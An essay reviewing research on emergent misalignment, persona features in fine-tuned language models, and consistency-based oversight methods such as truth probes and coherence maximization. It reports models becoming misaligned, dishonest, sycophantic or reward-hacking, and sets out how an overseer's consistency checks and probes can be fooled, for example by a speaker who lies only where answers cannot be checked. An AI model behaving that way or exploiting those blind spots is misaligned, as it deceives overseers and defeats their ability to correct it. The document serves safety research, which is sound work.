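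*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Most answers were acceptable even on the selected questions, so fine-tuning made the model less consistent instead of replacing one settled speaker with another. If the rate were 20% on every question, exactly one of two answers to the same question would be misaligned 32% of the time.

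In Betley and colleagues' most informative control, the insecure code was nearly the same, but the user asked for it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, as we would expect if the examples act as evidence about the Assistant's character.

Nadaf didn't reproduce that control's result on the smaller Qwen2.5 14B. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The first training step pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers with the insecure code than with the educational version, but its later behaviour didn't show this difference. The effect of the user's stated purpose may therefore depend on the model.

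The broader phenomenon has been easier to reproduce. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice, and trained control versions on good advice in the same fields. The table shows how often an automatic judge found the replies to eight unrelated questions coherent but misaligned:

| Model | Good advice, any field | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice |
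|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–0.4% | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0–0.4% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–0.4% | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Fine-tuning on these subjects was harmless when the advice was good, so the content of the advice must be responsible.

### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Of the 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations and kept the ten that made it most misaligned.

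The most powerful of these was the "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. It was active in every misaligned model the team examined.

Other results from this OpenAI team also suggest that training brought out personas the network already contained. Reinforcement learning on bad advice produced broad misalignment too, even though a reward is a single number and can't describe a malicious character. The written reasoning of some reasoning models trained this way included statements that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona. Training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, which would be surprising if the original Assistant had been erased.

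Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect of single features in their open models. One feature made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's replies misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning did. Only a fifth of the features they selected had such an effect, but features drawn at random from those that changed most during fine-tuning almost never did.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This may be because only the answers, which are in the Assistant's voice, are evidence that the Assistant itself is a villain. They leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written wording made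 the difference.

### Preventing the spread

If bad behaviour generalises beyond the training examples because they are evidence about the Assistant, a prompt that explains the examples should prevent this. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and removing it afterwards. This almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that models in four settings learned less of an unwanted behaviour when the training prompts asked for it. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training worked better.

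A simpler explanation doesn't involve characters. If the prompt already makes bad behaviour likely, training has little left to change, so the model may learn no general tendency towards it. Nadaf found that, at the first step of training, such a prompt reduced the push towards misalignment about ten times as much as a scrambled prompt of the same length. The prompt's meaning therefore matters, but both explanations allow for that.

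The bad behaviour may also persist only for prompts like those used in training. Nadaf cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which misalignment returned in contexts that resembled the training. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would then miss the badly behaved speaker.

Researchers can also intervene on the activations directly. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure and control traits such as sycophancy. As *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the method, prompts that encourage a trait produce one set of replies and ordinary prompts produce another, and

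persona vector = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Fine-tuning that changes a model's character shows up as movement along such a vector. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes how researchers use the vector for a bad trait preventively, by adding it while they fine-tune the model. As with the prompt that asks for an evil assistant, training no longer has to produce the trait itself. Nadaf reports a result by Drake and Eberstadt that fits this explanation. In a 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from the harmful direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though they ran each version only once.

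A persona vector needn't represent a whole character. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that the traits they induced were much weaker when the model was summarising or writing emails. A speaker with those traits would presumably keep them in a new task.

### A stored character or a general harmful direction

Fine-tuning might instead strengthen a general tendency towards harm that belongs to no character. A network could represent con men, crime reports and warnings on medicine bottles with the same internal direction. Training on bad advice would then push the model along this direction and make it harmful on many subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of this broad effect as still contested.

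Evidence that something existed before fine-tuning can't show whether it is a character or a harmful direction, because both could come from pre-training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted which questions would later get misaligned answers. This worked in both base and post-trained models, but the activations could have reflected how closely each question related to harm.

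Nadaf's main experiment has the same limitation. He had Qwen2.5 14B read identical replies after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and measured how its activations differed. From these differences he built a small set of directions, which was largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions he had built to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

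This is good evidence that the directions matter, but the difference between a reckless and a cautious speaker could represent a character or just recklessness. Removing the directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The model may have lost the ability to represent any bad adviser, which would prevent misalignment under either interpretation.

Traits unrelated to harm are a better test of whether a stored character has returned or only a harmful tendency. A character's manner, self-image and opinions on neutral subjects should return together. The evidence so far is against one consistent villain. Vetter and colleagues found that the three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of misalignment, and one produced a megalomaniac who wanted the world to worship him. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the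 Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while other harmful versions identified as aligned AI systems. Several stored characters could explain this difference, since some villains think well of themselves, but so could a harmful tendency that didn't change how the Assistant describes itself.

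In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that fine-tuning on harmful examples also damages the network's ability to keep characters distinct. They had four model families play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about morality ten times in each role. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Training on secure code instead raised the rate only to 48%.

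After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models also contradicted themselves more while playing the same character. GPT-4o's ratings for the same character and question differed by at least four points on a six-point scale in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 after fine-tuning on secure code and none before fine-tuning. A change of speaker would not obviously cause this, because a villain can have stable opinions. Much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself rather than the insecure code in particular. Across the four model families, the stability score fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code.

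Costa and Vicente also compared the misaligned models with the original models playing toxic characters. The toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, whereas most of the misaligned models rated nearly everything highly when no role was assigned. None of the toxic characters they tested matches this pattern, but it could still come from one they didn't test, or from one who lies on questionnaires.

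To distinguish these readings, researchers could add stories about two invented villains to a model's pre-training text. One villain would give bad financial advice and the other bad medical advice, and each would have its own harmless quirks and mistaken beliefs about geography. After post-training, they would fine-tune one copy of the model on bad financial advice and another on bad medical advice, without mentioning the villains. If each copy acquired the matching villain's quirks, a stored character would have returned. If both became equally harmful and neither acquired the quirks, a general harmful direction would be the better explanation.

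### Different beliefs or only different conduct

The villains' answers to geography questions would also show whether a returned speaker brings his own factual beliefs. The existing evidence mostly suggests that the speaker's conduct changes, not his factual beliefs. In the four model families Costa and Vicente studied, training on insecure code caused no detectable loss of accuracy on 228 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. A speaker with many false beliefs should have scored lower, but a malicious, well-informed speaker could still have answered correctly, since wrong answers on the test would harm nobody.

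In an emergently misaligned Llama, truth-probe scores changed for denials of atrocities but hardly at all for everyday facts. Any change in belief may therefore be limited to subjects on which the new speaker has something to gain or defend. Gemma's stable answers on general science suggest that drift may also be limited to certain subjects.

A fall in honesty would also suggest that a model still has the right information but doesn't always give it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the misaligned model with an honesty vector from the original model raised the score to between 75% and 79%, depending on the method, so the network apparently still represented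 honesty in much the same way as before fine-tuning.

The same steering only halved the rate of misaligned answers, to 21–24%, so becoming dishonest can't be the only way the model changed. An honest speaker can also be wrong, like a quack who believes his own advice. To test whether the model trained on bad medical advice acts like a quack or a liar, researchers could ask it about the same drug in an exam question and in a patient's request for help. A liar should answer the exam question correctly but mislead the patient, while a quack should make the same mistake in both.

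## Whose consistency should an overseer check?

An overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to trust a model, can't mark an answer right or wrong if no human knows the truth. This is already true of forecasts, and it may become common as models take on harder work. But an overseer can still check whether a model's answers contradict each other.

### Checks without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, imagine a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the model gives 40%, one of its forecasts must be wrong, although the overseer can't tell which. The general form of such a check is

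P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f is the model, P is a human-verifiable relation between the questions, and Q is a relation that the true answers must satisfy when P holds.

GPT-4 did badly on some checks of this kind. In 10.9% of pairs, its probabilities for an event and for the opposite event added up to more than 120% or less than 80%. It strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links the conditional probabilities of two events, in 58.8% of cases. Random sampling wasn't the main cause, since Fluri and colleagues found fewer than a fifth as many strong violations when they repeated identical questions as when they paraphrased them.

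An overseer who takes a contradiction as a sign that a model lacks the relevant knowledge may discard a correct answer. For example, the model might label a combination of two drugs dangerous when the prompt reads like a pharmacology journal, and safe when it reads like a supplement forum.

The opposite error is to trust a speaker who is coherent but wrong. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and the overseer asks each question in two wordings. If the errors come from unreliable recall and occur independently in each wording, both answers will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Agreement is then strong evidence, because answers that agree will be right about 94% of the time. But if every error comes from faithfully imitating one speaker with firm false beliefs, the two answers will always agree but still be right only 80% of the time, so the check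 is worthless.

### A probe trained on consistency alone

Researchers can also look for consistent beliefs inside the network. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a truth probe without labelling any statement as true or false. Like Lampinen and colleagues, they record activations for each question answered both "Yes" (statement x⁺) and "No" (statement x⁻). They then subtract the average activations for each ending, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the last word. Finally, they train the probe to assign each statement a probability p of being true that makes this quantity as small as possible:

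[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalises a probe that gives everything a probability of 0.5.

These are the values for some possible outputs on the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?":

| Probe's verdict | p(x⁺), "Yes" | p(x⁻), "No" | Squared difference | Penalty for indecision | Total |
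|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |

The objective rules out indecision and contradiction, but a probe that is confidently and consistently wrong scores as well as one that is right. Burns and colleagues knew that a probe could come out reversed, labelling every truth false, so they tried both ways of reading each probe and reported the more accurate reading. A probe that is right about geography and wrong about medicine is a harder problem, because it also scores perfectly and neither reading is accurate on both subjects.

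In practice the method often found something close to the truth. Across five models and ten sets of questions, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. An overseer would want a probe to stay accurate like this when a model's answers get worse, but the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models, so the test provides little evidence about them.

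### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the objective is compatible with any yes/no feature of the questions. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 otherwise. The feature might be that the question has an even number of letters, or that a medieval physician would answer yes. Now define a probe by

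p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the objective are zero and no probe can do better, even one that detects truth.

The proof shows that such probes satisfy the objective, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that training finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. They tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. To each review they added, at random, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes then accurately predicted Alice's opinion, but not whether the review was positive. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random had a similar effect on many of the probes, so the distracting feature doesn't have to be anyone's belief.

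Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may have detected whether two words matched rather than Alice's opinion itself, because her opinion and the proposed answer each use the word "positive" or "negative".

In another experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples in the prompt showed how she classified other texts by topic. She was correct except on texts about companies, which she deliberately misclassified because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answers that Alice would have given. The probes did well on other topics. They differed only in their random starting values, so an overseer using one of them had almost an even chance of getting Alice's answers instead of the correct ones. Two simpler methods, which group activations without using the consistency objective,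 mostly gave the correct answers.

More demanding consistency checks may not fix this. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a network that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and that those beliefs can satisfy the same logical rules as knowledge. Burns has suggested that a network contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features. Even if the list were short, the overseer would need a criterion besides consistency to choose from it.

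### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had much more success with a different kind of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a whole set of claims as true or false, and looks for labels that the base model can predict from one another. The score for a labelled set D is

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

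P is the probability the base model assigns to label yᵢ for claim xᵢ, given the other claims and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step the program picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes when it falls, which helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels. This table compares the results with those of other labels and of contrast-consistent search:

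| Task | Coherence maximization | Correct labels | GPT-4o's majority labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

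The last task matters most for an overseer. People were right on it only about 60% of the time, so the method brought out a skill that its human judges didn't have.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chatbot from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4. Overall, it did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. However, another Claude model did the scoring, so the comparison still depended on human-trained judgement.

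The TruthfulQA result is good news for anyone worried about imitation, because the method mostly found the truth even though a superstitious person's answers to those questions would also form a coherent set. In a test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the method still did fairly well when all the initial labels were wrong. On these questions, the base model seems to continue a pattern of true answers more easily than a pattern of popular errors.

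But the score doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model has read 99 labels from a careful scientist and gives a probability of 0.90 to the scientist's label for the next claim. After reading 99 labels from a herbalist who approves of every herbal remedy, it gives a probability of 0.97 to the herbalist's next label, because the rule is simple. At these probabilities, 100 labels from the scientist score 100 × ln 0.90, or about −10.5, and 100 from the herbalist score about −3.0. If neither set contains a contradiction, the method will select the herbalist's labels.

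To show how the method can fail, Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used the method to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance because the base model didn't associate quality with the sun. The method therefore can't find a concept that is obscure to the model. An obscure truth might be just as hard to find, and an overseer who didn't already know the right answers, as the overseer did in this test, might not be able to tell that the method had failed.

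### When truth is not the most prominent pattern

Later work supports this worry. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent feature of the data, so they built tests in which it wasn't. Instead of coherence maximization, they used a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. It repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels.

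One test used politicians' statements, each labelled with a fact-checker's verdict and a political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked which statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. In another test, Canavan and colleagues randomly added irrelevant features to correct and incorrect maths solutions. A character's agreement with a solution was more distracting than extra punctuation or a change of tense. We would expect both results if a network represents who believes a claim more prominently than whether it is true, although the maths result could also come from a match between words, as with Alice.

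Canavan and colleagues tried combining several unsupervised predictors, in the hope that one would predict the truth, and adding training on easy questions with known answers. Both remedies helped only partly, and no method did reliably well on any of the challenges.

A theory of why coherence works suggests the same weakness. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats debate between models, repeated relabelling and coherence maximization as versions of one procedure, which favours behaviour that is jointly probable under a pretrained model. It recommends using a pretrained model because that is the best available approximation to the process that generated the data. This is a good reason to expect coherent answers to resemble the training text. But when that text contains several coherent bodies of belief, the probable answer may be one that many people have written rather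 than the true one.

### Training a model to agree with itself

If contradictions make a model hard to trust, developers could train them away. Consistency training rewards a model for responding alike to prompts that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared four variants. Each one starts from a clean prompt and a version of it wrapped in something misleading, such as a user's wrong guess, and makes a different part of the model's processing match:

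| Variant | What training makes similar |
|---|---|
| Bias-augmented (BCT) | The written reply |
| Activation (ACT) | The activations that pass from layer to layer |
| MLP (MLPCT) | Activations inside the blocks that process each token separately |
| Attention (AttCT) | How much each token draws on each earlier token |

In the experiment closest to the mixture account, Gautam and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about a famous or notorious person in the prompt until the model began to answer as that person. They trained Gemma 3 27B to ignore such facts about Hitler, then tested it on 44 characters, 43 of them new. Training with BCT or MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any of the identities. Of the two, only MLPCT made the model's replies worse when the character was harmless. AttCT helped somewhat, and ACT's effect varied by character.

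No variant was best for everything, and making a model steadier in one situation could make it less safe in another. AttCT almost eliminated the influence of users' wrong guesses on one test, scoring 0.019 where untrained models score 1. BCT stopped Gemma from becoming distressed when a user kept rejecting its answers, while the three variants that match internal processing made the distress worse. But that BCT training also raised the success rate of harmful requests from 49% to 87%, apparently because Gemma had learned to keep engaging.

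These results show that training can make a model answer more like a single speaker. That speaker is only as accurate as the model's own replies to clean prompts, which serve as the training target and which nobody checks. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 yes/no questions wrong with a clean prompt and a different 30 wrong with a misleading one. An overseer who compares the answers will find 60 contradictions, which include every mistake. If consistency training then makes the model give its clean answers under both prompts, it will still get 30 questions wrong under each, but the overseer will find no contradictions and will have lost the only warning of those errors.

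Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training can make a model's fault worse. They trained models to have one of four faults, then applied one of seven consistency methods. Emergent misalignment became less common in 72% of runs, reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) in 63%, and reliance on accidental patterns in the data in 50%. Sycophancy (agreeing with users) became less common in only 25% of runs and usually became more common.

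ACT raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points in these models, although Gautam and colleagues found that it reduced the influence of users' guesses. The results differ because Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic before the training. Their replies to clean prompts often showed the same fault, so training spread it. The harm also depended on earlier post-training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed it in the post-trained versions.

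Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens those that are already stable. But when they fine-tuned models on their own single most probable replies as a control, without selecting for agreement, reward hacking and emergent misalignment also became less common in most runs, and sycophancy didn't increase. Some of the benefit of consistency training may therefore come from ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own text, while the selection step seems to have increased sycophancy.

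Developers who train for consistency also have to decide what should stay the same, because an Assistant that agrees with every user is a single, steady speaker that still gives contradictory answers. Improving one kind of consistency can also worsen others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but they rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule.

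### Four candidates

An overseer who wants consistent answers has to choose whose answers to compare. There are at least four candidates:

| Target | How to elicit it | What it could know beyond humans | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | Ask in the normal chat format, with varied cues | Anything post-training has taught it to use | Tells people what they want to hear, or repeats its trainers' mistakes |
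| A simulated expert | Describe a careful specialist in the prompt | Little, if the imitation is accurate | Shares the errors of real experts |
| The majority of speakers | Collect answers from many speakers and take the most common | More than any member, if their errors are independent | Popular misconceptions win |
| The model's own best estimate | Use a probe or search for coherent labels | Anything the network represents | Someone else's coherent beliefs can pass for it |

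The Assistant is the obvious choice because it is the speaker people use. It can also exceed human ability. Llama models trained on GPT-4o's labels guessed bloggers' gender with 77% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. But GPT-4o's labels did worse than labels chosen for internal coherence on TruthfulQA, and no better than ordinary human labels at judging helpfulness. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used in post-training may limit what such chatbots can judge. The Assistant can also change during long conversations, so an overseer should test it in those as well as in new ones.

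A simulated expert should avoid some of the Assistant's habits, such as agreeing with the user. But better imitation also brings the expert's accuracy closer to a human's. On the blogger task, an accurate imitation of a human judge would be right about 60% of the time, even if the network had the information to reach 80%. An overseer could ask for an expert who surpasses all humans, but the training text contains no such person's work, so the network might base the character on science fiction.

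It is also unclear how much the character contributes. Farquhar and colleagues tried the "Professor Smith" prompt from TruthfulQA with their probes on Chinchilla. Accuracy improved, but it also improved when they removed the professor and kept the instructions to be literal and careful. An overseer may get most of the benefit by asking the model to take care, without assigning it a character.

The majority of speakers can know more than any one of them. *Transcendence* describes a network trained on records of people's chess games that sometimes played better than every player in the data. The improvement depended on nearly always choosing the most probable move. This works like a vote in which scattered errors are outvoted, as with the simulated experts who each knew a fifth of the facts.

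Majority voting can correct independent errors but not widely shared ones. Suppose 101 speakers each answer a yes/no question correctly with probability 0.6. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 60% of them have picked up the same myth, the majority will be wrong every time, and asking more of them won't help. Chess blunders are probably more varied than beliefs about mirrors and bad luck, so voting is more likely to correct them. Sampling one chatbot ten times isn't a vote among independent speakers, because all ten answers may come from the same speaker with the same mistaken belief.

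An overseer would most want the model's own best estimate, if it has one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested whether a probe can recover knowledge that a speaker withholds. The "quirky" models were fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answers from the network's activations, even on problems harder than those used to train the probes. So a model that answers falsely as Bob may still represent the correct answer.

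Like other truth probes, though, this one may only be detecting what another speaker would have said, since the quirky models answer correctly when Bob is absent. Only questions that the truthful speaker gets wrong could settle this. Those are also the important questions for an overseer of a superhuman model, and nobody has the labels needed to find them. If Andreas is right that a model has no beliefs apart from those of its speakers, the model may also have no best estimate of its own for the probe to find.

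### Checking within a speaker before comparing speakers

The overseer can avoid some of these problems by separating two kinds of check. The first uses paraphrases and logically related questions, with the cues about the speaker held fixed, to test whether one speaker is coherent. If the Assistant contradicts itself here, unreliable knowledge or reasoning is a likely cause, and the overseer has good reason to distrust both answers. The second check changes only the speaker. If the answer changes too, it is better to treat this as a disagreement between witnesses. The overseer can use the disagreement to decide what to investigate further, but discarding both answers would waste what the better witness knows.

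To decide which source to believe, an overseer needs some answers that can eventually be checked, such as forecasts. The overseer could record what the Assistant, several simulated experts, the majority of those experts and a probe each predict about a thousand events, wait for the results, and then give more weight to whichever was most accurate. Checking consistency would still help detect problems, but the overseer would use forecasting accuracy to choose between equally coherent sources.

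This works only if accuracy on questions that can be settled carries over to those that can't. Canavan and colleagues' results with training on easy questions suggest that it may not. A speaker's motives could also matter. The dishonest car dealer lies only about what each customer can't check, and a speaker like that could build an excellent record on forecasts and still mislead the overseer on everything else.
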